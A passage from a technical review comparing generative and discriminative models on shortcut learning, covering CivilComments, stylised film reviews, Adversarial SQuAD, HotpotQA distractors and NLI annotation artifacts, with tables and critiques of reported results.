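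Li and colleagues also mapped which classifier does better at different shortcut sizes and noise levels, using 32 training examples. When the noise is strong, the generative classifier tends to be more accurate both overall and where the shortcut fails, because logistic regression, the discriminative classifier, overfits to the noise. The generative classifier tends to do worse on both measures when the noise is weak. At intermediate noise levels, there is a region where logistic regression is more accurate overall but the generative classifier does better where the shortcut fails. They place CivilComments in this region based on which classifier had done better on it, so the map does not independently predict that result.

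### Controlled experiments that favour the discriminative model

Kasa and colleagues object that linear discriminant analysis computes its weights in one step from a formula, while logistic regression reaches them gradually and can end up with a poor boundary when data are scarce. The comparison may therefore reflect the fitting method as much as the objective. They repeated the experiment with two small neural networks trained the same way and with nearly the same number of parameters.

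The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and predicted the label from the inputs. The generative one, a design called MADE, had 18,440 and predicted each input in turn from the label and the earlier inputs. The data again contained a core feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noise. The researchers removed the shortcut for the out-of-distribution test.

This time the discriminative network did better. It learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, while the generative network's boundary was curved and favoured the majority. Adding noise inputs reduced the generative network to near chance but barely affected the discriminative one. More training data did not close the gap. Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern with two small transformers, one predicting the label and the other predicting the inputs one by one.

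They regard these experiments as their main evidence about the mechanism, because the data, size and training procedure all match. But both generative networks describe each input with a single bell curve. The shortcut in these data has two peaks for each label, a tall one where it agrees with the label and a low one where it disagrees. A single bell curve cannot represent both peaks, and will tend to give the shortcut too much weight for the same reason linear discriminant analysis did. Language models don't have this restriction, since they can give any probability to any word. A fairer comparison would use a generative network that describes each input with a mixture of two or more curves.

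The effect of noise also suggests that the model is poorly fitted. Noise inputs are equally probable under both labels, so they cancel in an accurate generative classifier. If 64 of them bring a network close to chance, it must have learned slightly different noise distributions for the two labels, and the errors must have added up. This weakness of modelling the whole input is probably important in practice, but it isn't reliance on a shortcut.

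### Writing style as a shortcut

Kasa and colleagues then moved to real sentences, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite SST-2 film reviews in either Generation Z slang or imitation Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the most biased version, 90% of positive training reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. At test time, they assigned the styles at random and measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of style and sentiment.

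With this 90/10 split, the generative classifier, based on GPT-2, scored close to zero on its worst combination, compared with about 27% for BERT. The generative classifier was worse at every correlation strength, and the gap widened as the correlation grew. Kasa and colleagues report the same pattern for models of several sizes, with and without pretraining.

Both models reportedly reach about 90% overall accuracy. This figure must come from data in which style still correlated with sentiment. If the four combinations of style and sentiment are equally common, a model that gets one of them entirely wrong cannot score above 75%.

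Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, so they treat this experiment as a check that the toy results carry over to ordinary text. GPT-2's failures are concentrated where style conflicts with sentiment. The researchers argue that a general weakness in Shakespearean English doesn't explain this pattern, because it would cause failures on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike.

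The result is a serious problem for the view that generative classifiers weigh their evidence well. With exact probabilities, style could count against the right label by at most 2.2 nats, however long the review is, because later words add no further evidence about style once the first few have revealed it. A clearly positive review should overcome this penalty.

A trained network may not behave like this. Its training data contains few positive reviews in Shakespearean English, so it predicts each word of such a review a little less well. If each word adds 0.2 nats to the penalty, a 25-word review has a penalty of 5 nats instead of 2.2. This is a milder form of the double counting in naive Bayes. It would explain why style is such an effective shortcut, since style affects almost every word, whereas the word "fast" in the earlier example occurs once.

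### Two results from the same comments

Both groups also used CivilComments, so their results can be compared directly. Kasa and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained ones. Besides the discriminative and generative classifiers, they tested two "pseudo-generative" variants like those in the 2025 study: GPT-2 with the label after the text, and a model that fills in masked words, including the label. Both variants predict the label in a single pass, so this report treats them as answering discriminatively.

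| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 3M parameters | 30M | 120M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative (BERT) | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Generative, label first (GPT-2) | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Pseudo-generative, label last (GPT-2) | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Pseudo-generative, masked | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

The smallest generative model probably scored zero on the hardest group because it failed to detect any toxicity at all, though Kasa and colleagues describe the zero as complete failure on that group. The model's overall accuracy was 88.6% and its weighted F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is) was 0.833. Calling every comment non-toxic would produce the same scores. The smallest masked model also has these scores, so the zeros provide no evidence that either model relied on identities.

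The larger models do conflict with Li and colleagues' results. The next table gives overall accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Objective | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 120M |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4 / 35.7 | 91.9 / 42.2 |
| Generative, label first | 79.8 / 61.4 | 90.0 / 36.7 |
| Text and label, label last | 91.7 / 35.4 | 92.1 / 54.0 |

The discriminative results are roughly the same in both studies, but the generative results differ. The generative classifier scores highest of the three on the worst group in one study and lowest in the other. Putting the label last makes no difference in one study and helps by 12 points in the other. The set-ups compare as follows.

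| Choice | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generative network | Llama-style, 15M or 42M parameters | GPT-2-style, 3M to 120M, or pretrained with 137M |
| Discriminative network | The same network, plus a separate encoder with 67M | BERT-style, 3M to 120M, or pretrained with 110M |
| Label frequencies at test | Ignored | Ignored by the description, included in the printed formula |
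| Checkpoint chosen by | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
| Training settings | Tuned for the generative model by how well it predicts text | One learning rate and batch size for all models |
| Identities | Includes "other religions" | Includes "Jewish" |
| Random seeds | Several runs with different settings | One |

Model size is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap, because Li and colleagues' generative classifier had at most 42 million parameters and scored far above Kasa and colleagues' model with 120 million. The slightly different identities could change which group scores worst, but that probably wouldn't account for such a large gap.

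The choice of checkpoint is a better candidate. Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, so it rewards catching the rare toxic ones. Weighted F1 mostly rewards getting the common label right. For the invented classifier with the two bell curves, ignoring the base rate raises class-balanced accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1% but lowers weighted F1 from 0.916 to 0.863. Selecting checkpoints by these two metrics would therefore favor opposite versions of the same classifier. In each study, the generative model looks like the version that scores higher on the metric used to select it.

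The treatment of label frequencies could have the same effect. Kasa and colleagues state that their rule assumes equally common labels, but their printed sum starts with the label token and so includes the label's own probability. If their code does this too, it gives "non-toxic" an advantage of about 2 nats. Even without that advantage, the model may favour the common label. It was trained on about 239,000 non-toxic comments and 31,000 toxic ones, so it probably predicts words slightly better after the non-toxic label. An advantage of 0.02 nats per word would add another 2 nats over a 100-word comment.

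The threshold might also explain the bottom row, where the two overall accuracies are nearly equal, because overall accuracy changes very little near its maximum. If the invented classifier lowers its threshold by about 0.4 standard deviations, it catches 65.5% of toxic comments instead of 48.8%, while its overall accuracy falls only from 92.3% to 91.2%. Differences in tuning or random seed could produce a shift of this size.

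Kasa and colleagues suggest instead that the single pass protects the pseudo-generative models, because they don't have to score the whole text under each label. This fits the idea that small errors add up over many words. Li and colleagues' result with the label last does not refute it, since their generative model may have had the better threshold. But the explanation is only plausible so far. The pretrained GPT-2 variant with the label last scored 40.6%, below pretrained BERT.

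Researchers could settle much of this without training new models. For each classifier, they could vary the threshold and plot worst-group accuracy against overall accuracy. If the generative classifier's curve lies above the discriminative one's, the generative classifier has learned something more useful about these comments. They could also directly measure the effect of mentioning an identity by comparing toxic comments that mention one with toxic comments that don't, and doing the same for non-toxic comments.

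### Whether the shortcut is in the context or in the text

Kasa and colleagues argue that architecture and size cannot explain why the generative models did worse, because they did worse in both the controlled and the realistic experiments. This follows only if the failures had the same cause in each experiment. The bell curves may have caused them in the toy problems, and the threshold may have caused them on CivilComments. The film reviews are their strongest evidence, because the training set doesn't obviously favor style or sentiment, and the failures occur where the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

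That result is still compatible with Lewis and Fan's. In the SQuAD experiment, the shortcut was a property of the paragraph. A question-scoring model takes the paragraph as given and predicts only the question, whose words the shortcut did not affect. In the film reviews, the shortcut was in the text that the generative classifier has to predict, so learning the connection between style and label lowered its loss.

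GQA would have the same difficulty if the shortcut were in the wording of the questions. Suppose researchers rewrote SQuAD's training questions in slang when the answer comes early in the paragraph and in Shakespearean English when it comes late, and assigned the styles at random at test time. The decoder receives each word's distance from the answer, so it could learn which style goes with which position. Every word in a question's style would then count as evidence of where the answer is. The film review results suggest that GQA might do worse than a discriminative reader on this test, even though it did far better when the shortcut was in the paragraph.

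## Adding distractors at test time

Another kind of test adds misleading text at test time instead of putting a shortcut in the training set, as the experiments with biased data did. Researchers can therefore run it on any model that already answers SQuAD questions. Lewis and Fan reported that GQA had the best scores so far on the standard version of this test, but discriminative readers had already done better. GQA's stronger result came from a different test, in which it searched a whole article.

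### A sentence that almost answers the question

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built Adversarial SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of a paragraph and leaving the question and answer unchanged. For example, one paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." With this sentence added, an ensemble of BiDAF models changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

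The procedure has four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
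3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar. Three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences per question. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one at random and uses it for every model.

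AddOneSent is the cleaner test for comparing models, because AddSent also penalises ordinary inconsistency. On AddSent, one mistake in five attempts counts as a failure. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent. When people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on AddSent, they chose something from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

Models did far worse than people. Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent. In 96.6% of the new errors made by the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, the model predicted a span in the added sentence.

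The added sentence disrupts two shortcuts. If a model picks any answer of the right type, the fake answer is a second candidate, and the shortcut can't distinguish it from the correct one. If the model picks the span surrounded by the most words from the question, it may now pick the fake answer. The second effect seems to be strong. Among questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

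Discriminative models also handled distractors better when the question was short. Questions of at most eight words made up 32.7% of those the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. A distractor made by changing one word of a long question still shares many words with it, whereas changing one word of a short question can make the distractor irrelevant.

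An accurate question-scoring model should be less sensitive to question length. Words that are equally probable under both answers cancel, however many there are, so the choice between the answers depends on the changed words, such as "Earth" in the gravity example. If GQA works this way, its lead over discriminative readers should grow as questions get longer. Lewis and Fan report only overall averages, so their results do not test this.

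### GQA's scores and a mislabelled rival

GQA scored 47.3 F1 on AddSent and 57.8 on AddOneSent. Lewis and Fan list the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader at 46.6 and 56.0, and QANet at 45.2 and 55.7. GQA therefore leads the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, the next-best model in the table, by 0.7 points on AddSent and 1.8 on AddOneSent. Lewis and Fan claim an improvement of "up to 2.1 F1" over the best previous work, but 2.1 is GQA's lead over QANet. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so even the 1.8-point lead could be due to chance.

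The row for the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader also appears to be wrong. Its scores are identical to the ones Jia and Liang measured for an earlier model, the Mnemonic Reader, which scored only 78.5 on unchanged questions. The later model is the one with 86.6 F1 on SQuAD's test set. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2017, later revised) reports that the later model scored 58.5 on AddSent and 67.0 on AddOneSent.

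| Model | Unchanged F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Drop to AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 83.9 | 47.3 | 57.8 | 36.6 |
| QANet | 84.6 | 45.2 | 55.7 | 39.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.6 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 28.1 |

Combining the later model's 86.6 with the earlier model's 46.6 would give a drop of 40.0 points, and GQA would look more robust. With the correct score, the discriminative reader loses 8.5 points less than GQA and ends up 11.2 points ahead. (The drops are approximate, because the altered paragraphs come from SQuAD's development set and three of the unchanged scores come from its test set. The models' scores on the two sets differ by less than a point.)

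The results still don't support the claim after adjusting for accuracy on unchanged questions. A straight line fitted to Jia and Liang's 16 models gives an expected AddSent score of about 0.55 times the score on unchanged questions, minus 5.2. Effective robustness is the number of points a model scores above that line. It is about 6 for GQA and 4 for QANet, but 9 for the Mnemonic Reader and 16 for the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader. The line is rough, since the best of the 16 models scored only 81.1 on unchanged questions, but leaving out the weakest model, a logistic regression, changes these figures by only about a point.

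Pretraining does not obviously explain the difference in robustness either, because the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader's ELMo word vectors resemble the pretrained vectors in GQA. Hu and colleagues also gave their model grammatical tags and a second training stage that rewards overlap with the correct answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. It does show that a discriminative model can be considerably more robust than GQA on this test.

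Other discriminative models also outscored GQA. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) tested two readers trained on ordinary SQuAD. They scored 52.6 and 57.7 F1 on AddSent when given the whole paragraph. Their scores rose to 59.7 and 58.5 when a separate model first selected the most relevant sentence, and to 84.2 and 82.5 when they were given the correct sentence. Most of the loss therefore comes from looking for the answer in the wrong sentence.

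*QANet* (2018) offers another explanation for robustness. Noise in the artificial training data may have made the model less sensitive to added sentences. Like the choice of a second training stage, this noise is unrelated to whether a model predicts the question.

The distractor's position is another complication, because the distractor is always the last sentence and a model that ignores last sentences has an advantage. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on paragraphs with automatically generated distractors, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained model had mostly learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, it scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original model.

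GQA did not train on distractors, but its answer prior might still give low probability to a closing sentence about an unrelated person. That would improve its score without using the question. Reporting the prior's probabilities for the real and fake answers would show how much of GQA's resistance comes from the prior and how much from the decoder.

### Searching a whole article

GQA did better in a test with more natural distractors. Lewis and Fan paired each SQuAD question with the entire Wikipedia article instead of a single paragraph. They compared GQA with two discriminative readers, DrQA and Weaver, each trained either on single paragraphs or on whole documents.

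| Model | Training text | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | Paragraphs | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| Weaver | Paragraphs | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| DrQA | Documents | 64.7 | 73.2 |
| Weaver | Documents | 67.0 | 75.9 |
| GQA | Paragraphs | 71.4 | 78.4 |

GQA scored 2.5 F1 points above the best competing model, although it had never been trained on whole documents. Its score fell 5.3 points from its development score on single paragraphs, while the paragraph-trained Weaver's fell 12.7.

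The likely reason is that the two kinds of model normalise their probabilities differently. A discriminative reader trained on single paragraphs divides a total probability of 1 among the spans of each paragraph, even if none of them answers the question. If a question asks for a year, the reader may assign a probability of 0.9 to the only year in an irrelevant paragraph, but only 0.6 to the correct year in the right paragraph because that paragraph contains two other years. The wrong year is then selected because it has the highest probability in the article.

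In GQA's decoder, the probabilities add up to 1 over possible questions, so an irrelevant paragraph can give the actual question a low probability under every candidate answer. The answer prior would make spans from different paragraphs hard to compare again, because its probabilities add up to 1 over the spans of each paragraph. Lewis and Fan avoid this by multiplying the question's probability by the prior network's raw score for the span.

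This is a real advantage of scoring the question, and it does concern a shortcut, because the model no longer automatically picks a lone candidate of the right type. But the advantage comes from comparing scores across paragraphs, and a discriminative reader can gain much of it by training on documents, as Weaver did when its score rose from 69.7 to 75.9. GQA was also 1.3 points ahead of Weaver on single paragraphs, which may account for half of its remaining lead. GQA also takes a lot of computation to run. If an article has 40 paragraphs and GQA considers 250 spans in each, it has to score the question 10,000 times.

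### Adding a term to a discriminative loss

In *QAInfomax*, Yeh and Chen (2019) agreed with Lewis and Fan that a reader trained only to predict where an answer starts and ends can succeed with shortcuts. They kept a discriminative reader instead of training a model to generate the question, and added a term to the reader's loss that encourages the answer's representation to carry more information about the rest of the input.

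The term is based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing it exactly would be difficult, so Yeh and Chen train a small scoring function g to recognise which pairs of vectors belong together. If x and y come from the same example, and x̄ and ȳ come from a different one, training maximises

log g(x,y) + ½ log(1 − g(x,ȳ)) + ½ log(1 − g(x̄,y)).

They add two terms of this kind to the usual span loss. The local term pairs a word of the answer with the other answer words and the five words on either side. The global term pairs a summary of the whole answer with every other word in the question and paragraph. The weighted sum of the two terms is multiplied by 0.3, and the global term gets half as much weight as the local one.

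They fine-tuned BERT-base as their reader on ordinary SQuAD, without distractors. The table shows F1, with GQA's development-set score in the first column.

| Model | Unchanged | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 83.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 51.0 | 63.4 |
| BERT-base, global term only | – | 52.2 | 63.7 |
| BERT-base, local term only | – | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| BERT-base, both terms | 88.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 |

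With both extra terms, BERT-base scored about 7 points above GQA on AddSent and AddOneSent. But it was already 3.7 and 5.6 points ahead without them, so their effect is better measured against BERT-base alone. They added 3.5 points on AddSent and 1.5 on AddOneSent, and did not lower accuracy on unchanged questions. All of these scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of at least three runs. The extra terms also slowed training by 28%.

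The global term resembles question scoring more closely than the local term does, because it makes the answer's representation informative about the question. But on its own it helped less than the local term, which doesn't involve the question at all. The differences are small, and they don't support the idea that models resist distractors because they explain the question.

BERT-base also helps test whether pretraining solves the problem. It answered unchanged questions much better than GQA, but it lost 37.5 points on AddSent, about as much as GQA did. The Reinforced Mnemonic Reader was less accurate than BERT-base on unchanged questions but beat it by 7.5 points on AddSent. It even beat BERT-base with both terms by 4.0 points, so Yeh and Chen's claim to the best result is also doubtful. Their table also lists the earlier Mnemonic Reader's scores under the later model's name, but readers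 can spot the mistake there from the score of 78.5 on unchanged questions.

### The pull of shared words

A model that predicts questions can have its own bias towards shared words. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* measures overlap as the share of a question's words that also occur in the context:

overlap = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|.

Four question generators trained on SQuAD tended to produce questions with higher overlap than those in their training data. For a paragraph about the iPod as an entertainment and business device, a person wrote "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", which has an overlap of 0.29. For the same answer, a generator produced "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", which has an overlap of 0.64.

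The study used these generators to create extra training data, not to score answers. Adding any of the four generated datasets lowered BERT-large's EM on low-overlap test questions by 0.6 to 1.9 points, but three of the four raised BERT-base's. Replacing shared words in existing questions with synonyms helped more reliably, raising BERT-base's EM on low-overlap questions by 2.7 points with only 70,000 extra questions.

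A general preference for shared words would not harm a question-scoring model, because the paragraph is the same for every candidate answer. If "television" is equally easy to copy under all of them, it does not affect their ranking. The preference does harm when the decoder copies mainly from the words around the marked answer. In Adversarial SQuAD, the fake answer sits in a sentence built largely from the words of the question.

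The ABC example shows how this could go wrong. Its distractor keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution", and changes "ABC" and "domestic". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two answers have equal priors and the correct sentence paraphrases the question, so that each of the four kept words is twice as probable under the fake answer, "Central Park", as under the true one. Together, these words favour the fake answer by 16 to 1. If "ABC" and "domestic" are each five times as probable under the true answer, they favour it by 25 to 1, and the true answer's probability is 0.61. If they are each only three times as probable, that probability falls to 0.36.

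"ABC" may help even less. If the paragraph is mainly about ABC, the name is likely to appear in any question about it, whichever answer the decoder is given. "Domestic" alone would then have to outweigh all four kept words. This may happen often, because the distractor contained a changed name in 75 of the 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang examined.

GQA's copying mechanism could strengthen the preference further, since it raises the probability of any question word that the decoder attends to in the paragraph. Training the decoder on questions with synonyms in place of shared words might weaken the preference. Measuring GQA's accuracy on Adversarial SQuAD separately for questions with high and low overlap with the distractor would be a more direct check.

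### Shortcuts in questions that need two passages

HotpotQA contains 113,000 multi-hop questions, which require facts from two passages. Each comes with ten Wikipedia passages. Two contain the evidence, and the other eight are distractors that a program selected for their similarity to the question.

One question asks when the university represented by the 2011–12 VCU Rams basketball team was founded. The first passage identifies the university as Virginia Commonwealth University, and the second gives its founding year as 1838. But if no other passage mentions a founding year, a model can find the answer by looking for "founded", without using the first passage.

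Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, looked at 50 questions that need a linking entity like this university and found that 26 allowed such a shortcut. They then built an adversarial test set with a procedure called AddDoc. It copies the passage that contains the answer and, in the copy, replaces the answer with a similar word, or with a random answer if it can't find one. It also replaces the passage's title throughout the copy with an unrelated one, which usually breaks the link to the other passage.

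In the VCU example, the added passage is about "Dartmouth University" and is almost identical to the original but gives 1938 as the founding year. A model that looks only for "founded" now has two candidates. The correct answer stays the same because the team did not represent Dartmouth. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

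AddDoc replaces an old distractor with each new passage, so the total stays at ten. Because a model could identify the fake passage from its unfamiliar title alone, AddDoc also adds a real passage containing that title. It leaves comparison questions, which make up 21% of the development set, unchanged.

Jiang and Bansal's discriminative baseline fell from 42.3 EM on the ordinary set to 26.7 on the adversarial one. Also training it to identify the supporting sentences raised its adversarial score to 34.0. A different discriminative model, which processes the question in two steps and was trained to find the linking entity, scored 34.7. As with Adversarial SQuAD, changing a discriminative model's design or supervision made it considerably more robust.

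### Scoring the question from two passages

Dua, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering*, used question scoring to choose the evidence. For a pair of passages c, their model factors the joint probability into three parts:

p(a,q,c) = p(a|q,c) × p(q|c) × p(c).

The middle factor is the probability of the question given the pair, and the last factor is a prior over pairs, which estimates how well two passages go together without using the question. The model picks the pair with the highest p(q|c) × p(c), and a separate model then answers the question from that pair alone. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so scoring every pair is feasible, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of passages.

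Dua and colleagues use question scoring only to choose passages. The final step, p(a|q,c), is an ordinary answer-generating reader. They therefore test a narrower claim than Lewis and Fan's, namely that scoring the question helps a model find the right evidence.

The baseline is a discriminative selector that estimates p(c|q). Both selectors use T5-base, a pretrained network with 220 million parameters, and pass their chosen pair to the same larger T5 model. They are therefore much more closely matched than GQA and its rivals. Selection accuracy is the share of questions for which the selector finds the right evidence, and F1 measures the final answers.

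| Selector | Ordinary selection accuracy (%) | Ordinary F1 | Adversarial selection accuracy (%) | Adversarial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, pairs | 95.3 | 79.5 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Question-scoring, pairs | 97.5 | 81.9 | 96.3 | 80.1 |
| Discriminative, sentences | 97.6 | – | 90.9 | – |
| Question-scoring, sentences | 90.6 | – | 89.2 | – |

The reported gain of 4.9 points on the adversarial set is in selection accuracy, and the gain in answer F1 is 4.1 points. The question-scoring selector was also 2.2 points more accurate than the baseline on the ordinary set, so a little under half of the 4.9 points is unrelated to the adversarial passages. Its error rate still rose less on the adversarial set, from 2.5% to 3.7%, while the baseline's rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. The whole system scored 81.9 F1 on the ordinary set, close to the 82.2 of the best earlier system in the comparison, and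 was 1.2 points ahead of that system on the adversarial set.

A second table in the paper gives the discriminative pair selector's adversarial accuracy as 96.3%, which would erase the gain. This is probably a misprint. The selector would have done better with adversarial passages than without them, but the text describes a drop of about 4% in selection accuracy, and its final F1 fell by 3.5 points.

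The results for selecting sentences are less favourable. When the models had to choose a set of sentences instead of a pair of passages, the question-scoring selector lost 1.4 points on the adversarial set, while the discriminative one lost 6.7. But the question-scoring selector's original score was so much lower that it still did worse on the adversarial set. Dua and colleagues attribute this to the much larger number of possible sets. They got their best results, 98.1% and 97.2%, by scoring pairs of passages and training the model to predict the relevant sentences along with the question.

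It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from scoring the question. AddDoc breaks the link between the two passages, and the prior p(c) is meant to score whether passages belong together. The prior doesn't take the question as input, so it can't match words like "founded" and must rely on other signs, such as a shared name. In the VCU example, it could reject the Dartmouth passage because the basketball passage doesn't mention Dartmouth. The decoder might be less able to reject it, because the Dartmouth passage explains "university" and "founded" as well as the original does.

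The decoder did learn something about such links. Given passages on the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team and on the America East Conference, it generated a question about the former name of the conference the team plays in, without naming the conference. But Dua and colleagues don't report how often the prior alone finds the right pair. Adding the same prior to the discriminative selector would show whether the decoder contributes anything beyond the prior.

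The training method matters too. Alongside the correct pair, the decoder trains on randomly chosen wrong pairs, with a term that rewards low probability for each question word:

Σₜ log(1 − p(qₜ|q₁…qₜ₋₁,c_wrong)).

A word with probability 0.9 under a wrong pair gets a penalty of 2.3 nats, and one with probability 0.01 gets almost none. This penalty pushes the decoder to use the passages, much as discriminative fine-tuning pushes GQA's decoder to use the answer. The selector's advantage may therefore come partly from learning to reject wrong pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that it is all due to generative training.

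## Choosing which part of the input to generate

GQA did well when the shortcut was in the paragraph, which it conditions on, but generative classifiers did badly on film reviews, where the shortcut was in the text they had to predict. This suggests that designers could counter an artifact by finding which part of the input carries it, conditioning on that part and generating the rest. Researchers have tried this mainly on natural language inference, where it removes the artifact almost completely but produces classifiers that are much less accurate than discriminative ones.

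### One-sided artifacts

An artifact is one-sided if one part of the input predicts the answer on its own, even though the task should require both. VQA has these artifacts in its questions, so a model given no images could answer nearly half of them. Natural language inference has such artifacts in the hypothesis.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) attributes these artifacts to the way crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. In one example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The neutral hypothesis, which the premise neither supports nor contradicts, is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." If crowdworkers often add a motive to make a hypothesis neutral, a classifier can learn to associate motives with the neutral label and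 predict it without using the premise.

Asael and colleagues trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 70.8% of SNLI's test examples correctly. On MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text, it scored 59.8%. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

### Moving the artifact into the prior

A question-scoring model multiplies p(a|c) by p(q|a,c). Bayes' rule also allows a split in which the model generates the context:

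p(a|q,c) = p(c|q,a) × p(a|q) / p(c|q).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so

p(a|q,c) ∝ p(c|q,a) × p(a|q).

The factor p(a|q) is the probability of the answer given only the question. It contains everything a model could learn without the image, including that "tennis" is a common answer to "What sport is". To remove these patterns, a designer can train a model of p(c|q,a) and replace p(a|q) with a uniform prior over answers.

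Suppose a photograph shows a dry lawn, the question is "What colour is the grass?", and the only candidates are "green" and "brown". The following numbers are invented. In training, the answer to this question was "green" 95% of the time, and the photograph is ten times as probable if the answer is "brown". With the learned prior, the probability of "brown" is

(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 0.50 / 1.45 = 0.34,

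so the model answers "green". With a uniform prior, the probability of "brown" is 10/11, or 0.91.

Lewis and Fan use the grass question to argue for generating the question instead. They say a model cannot give the question a high probability without learning a dependency between the image and the word "grass". They are right, but this dependency does not help the model choose the answer, because grass in the picture makes a question about grass more probable whatever the answer is, and this effect cancels in the log odds.

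The choice between "green" and "brown" depends on how probable the word "grass" is given each answer. When nearly all the grass in the training data is green, a decoder can predict "grass" better by using the answer "green". If the word is five times as probable after "green" as after "brown", it adds 1.6 nats in favour of "green", even for the dry lawn. A decoder that also used the lawn's colour would avoid the mistake, but dry lawns are rare in training, so learning this would hardly lower its loss. Lewis and Fan did not test this case.

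What a uniform prior can remove therefore depends on what the model generates.

| What the model generates | Score for an answer | What a uniform prior removes |
|---|---|---|
| The question | p(q\|a,c) × p(a\|c) | Patterns in the context alone |
| The context | p(c\|q,a) × p(a\|q) | Patterns in the question alone |
| The whole input | p(q,c\|a) × p(a) | Differences in how common the answers are |

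Li and colleagues' classifiers generate the whole input, so they still learn any artifact in the text and need better evidence to outweigh it. GQA generates the question but learns its prior from the data, so it also keeps the patterns in the paragraph.

### When the prior is worth keeping

A uniform prior also discards legitimate knowledge. Most grass really is green, and for a blurred photograph "green" is the sensible answer. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, work out when to keep such knowledge for a related task, choosing the caption that fits an image. They assume that the probability of an image given its caption is the same in training and testing, and that only the frequencies of the captions change. If t is a caption and i an image, the best score is then

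p_train(t|i) × p_test(t) / p_train(t).

If captions are as frequent at test time as in training, the last two factors cancel and the model should keep its prior. If all captions are equally common at test time, the model should divide out its prior. For cases in between, Lin and colleagues divide by p_train(t) raised to a power α between 0 and 1.

Both extremes occur in practice. In an example from one benchmark, the right caption is "people are posing in a kitchen" and the wrong one describes them as cooking. Cooking is slightly more common in kitchens than posing, so dividing out the prior helps. Other benchmarks make wrong captions by scrambling the words of the right one. The prior is useful there because scrambled sentences are improbable, so a language model can often choose correctly without the image.

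Lin and colleagues estimate the prior without generating any images. They give an ordinary captioning model pictures of random noise, then use the resulting estimate to correct the model's scores. The same correction would work for a discriminative question-answering model, which could divide p(a|q,c) by an estimate of p(a|q). With exact probabilities, this gives the same ranking of answers as generating the context under a uniform prior. A model that generates the context is therefore worth building only if it outperforms this correction, which takes much less computation.

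### Subtracting the artifact during training

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) proposes conditioning on the hypothesis and generating the premise. It illustrates this with a toy task in which the premise and hypothesis are short strings, and the premise entails the hypothesis if their first letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in "c". For example, the premise "a" entails "ac" but not "b". A discriminative model can fit these data by looking only for "c", but a model that generates the premise has to use the hypothesis's first letter, because the "c" doesn't indicate whether the premise was "a" or "b".

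Generating real premises seemed too difficult, so Belinkov and colleagues used an approximation. If P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label, Bayes' rule gives

log p(P|y,H) = log p(y|P,H) − log p(y|H) + log p(P|H).

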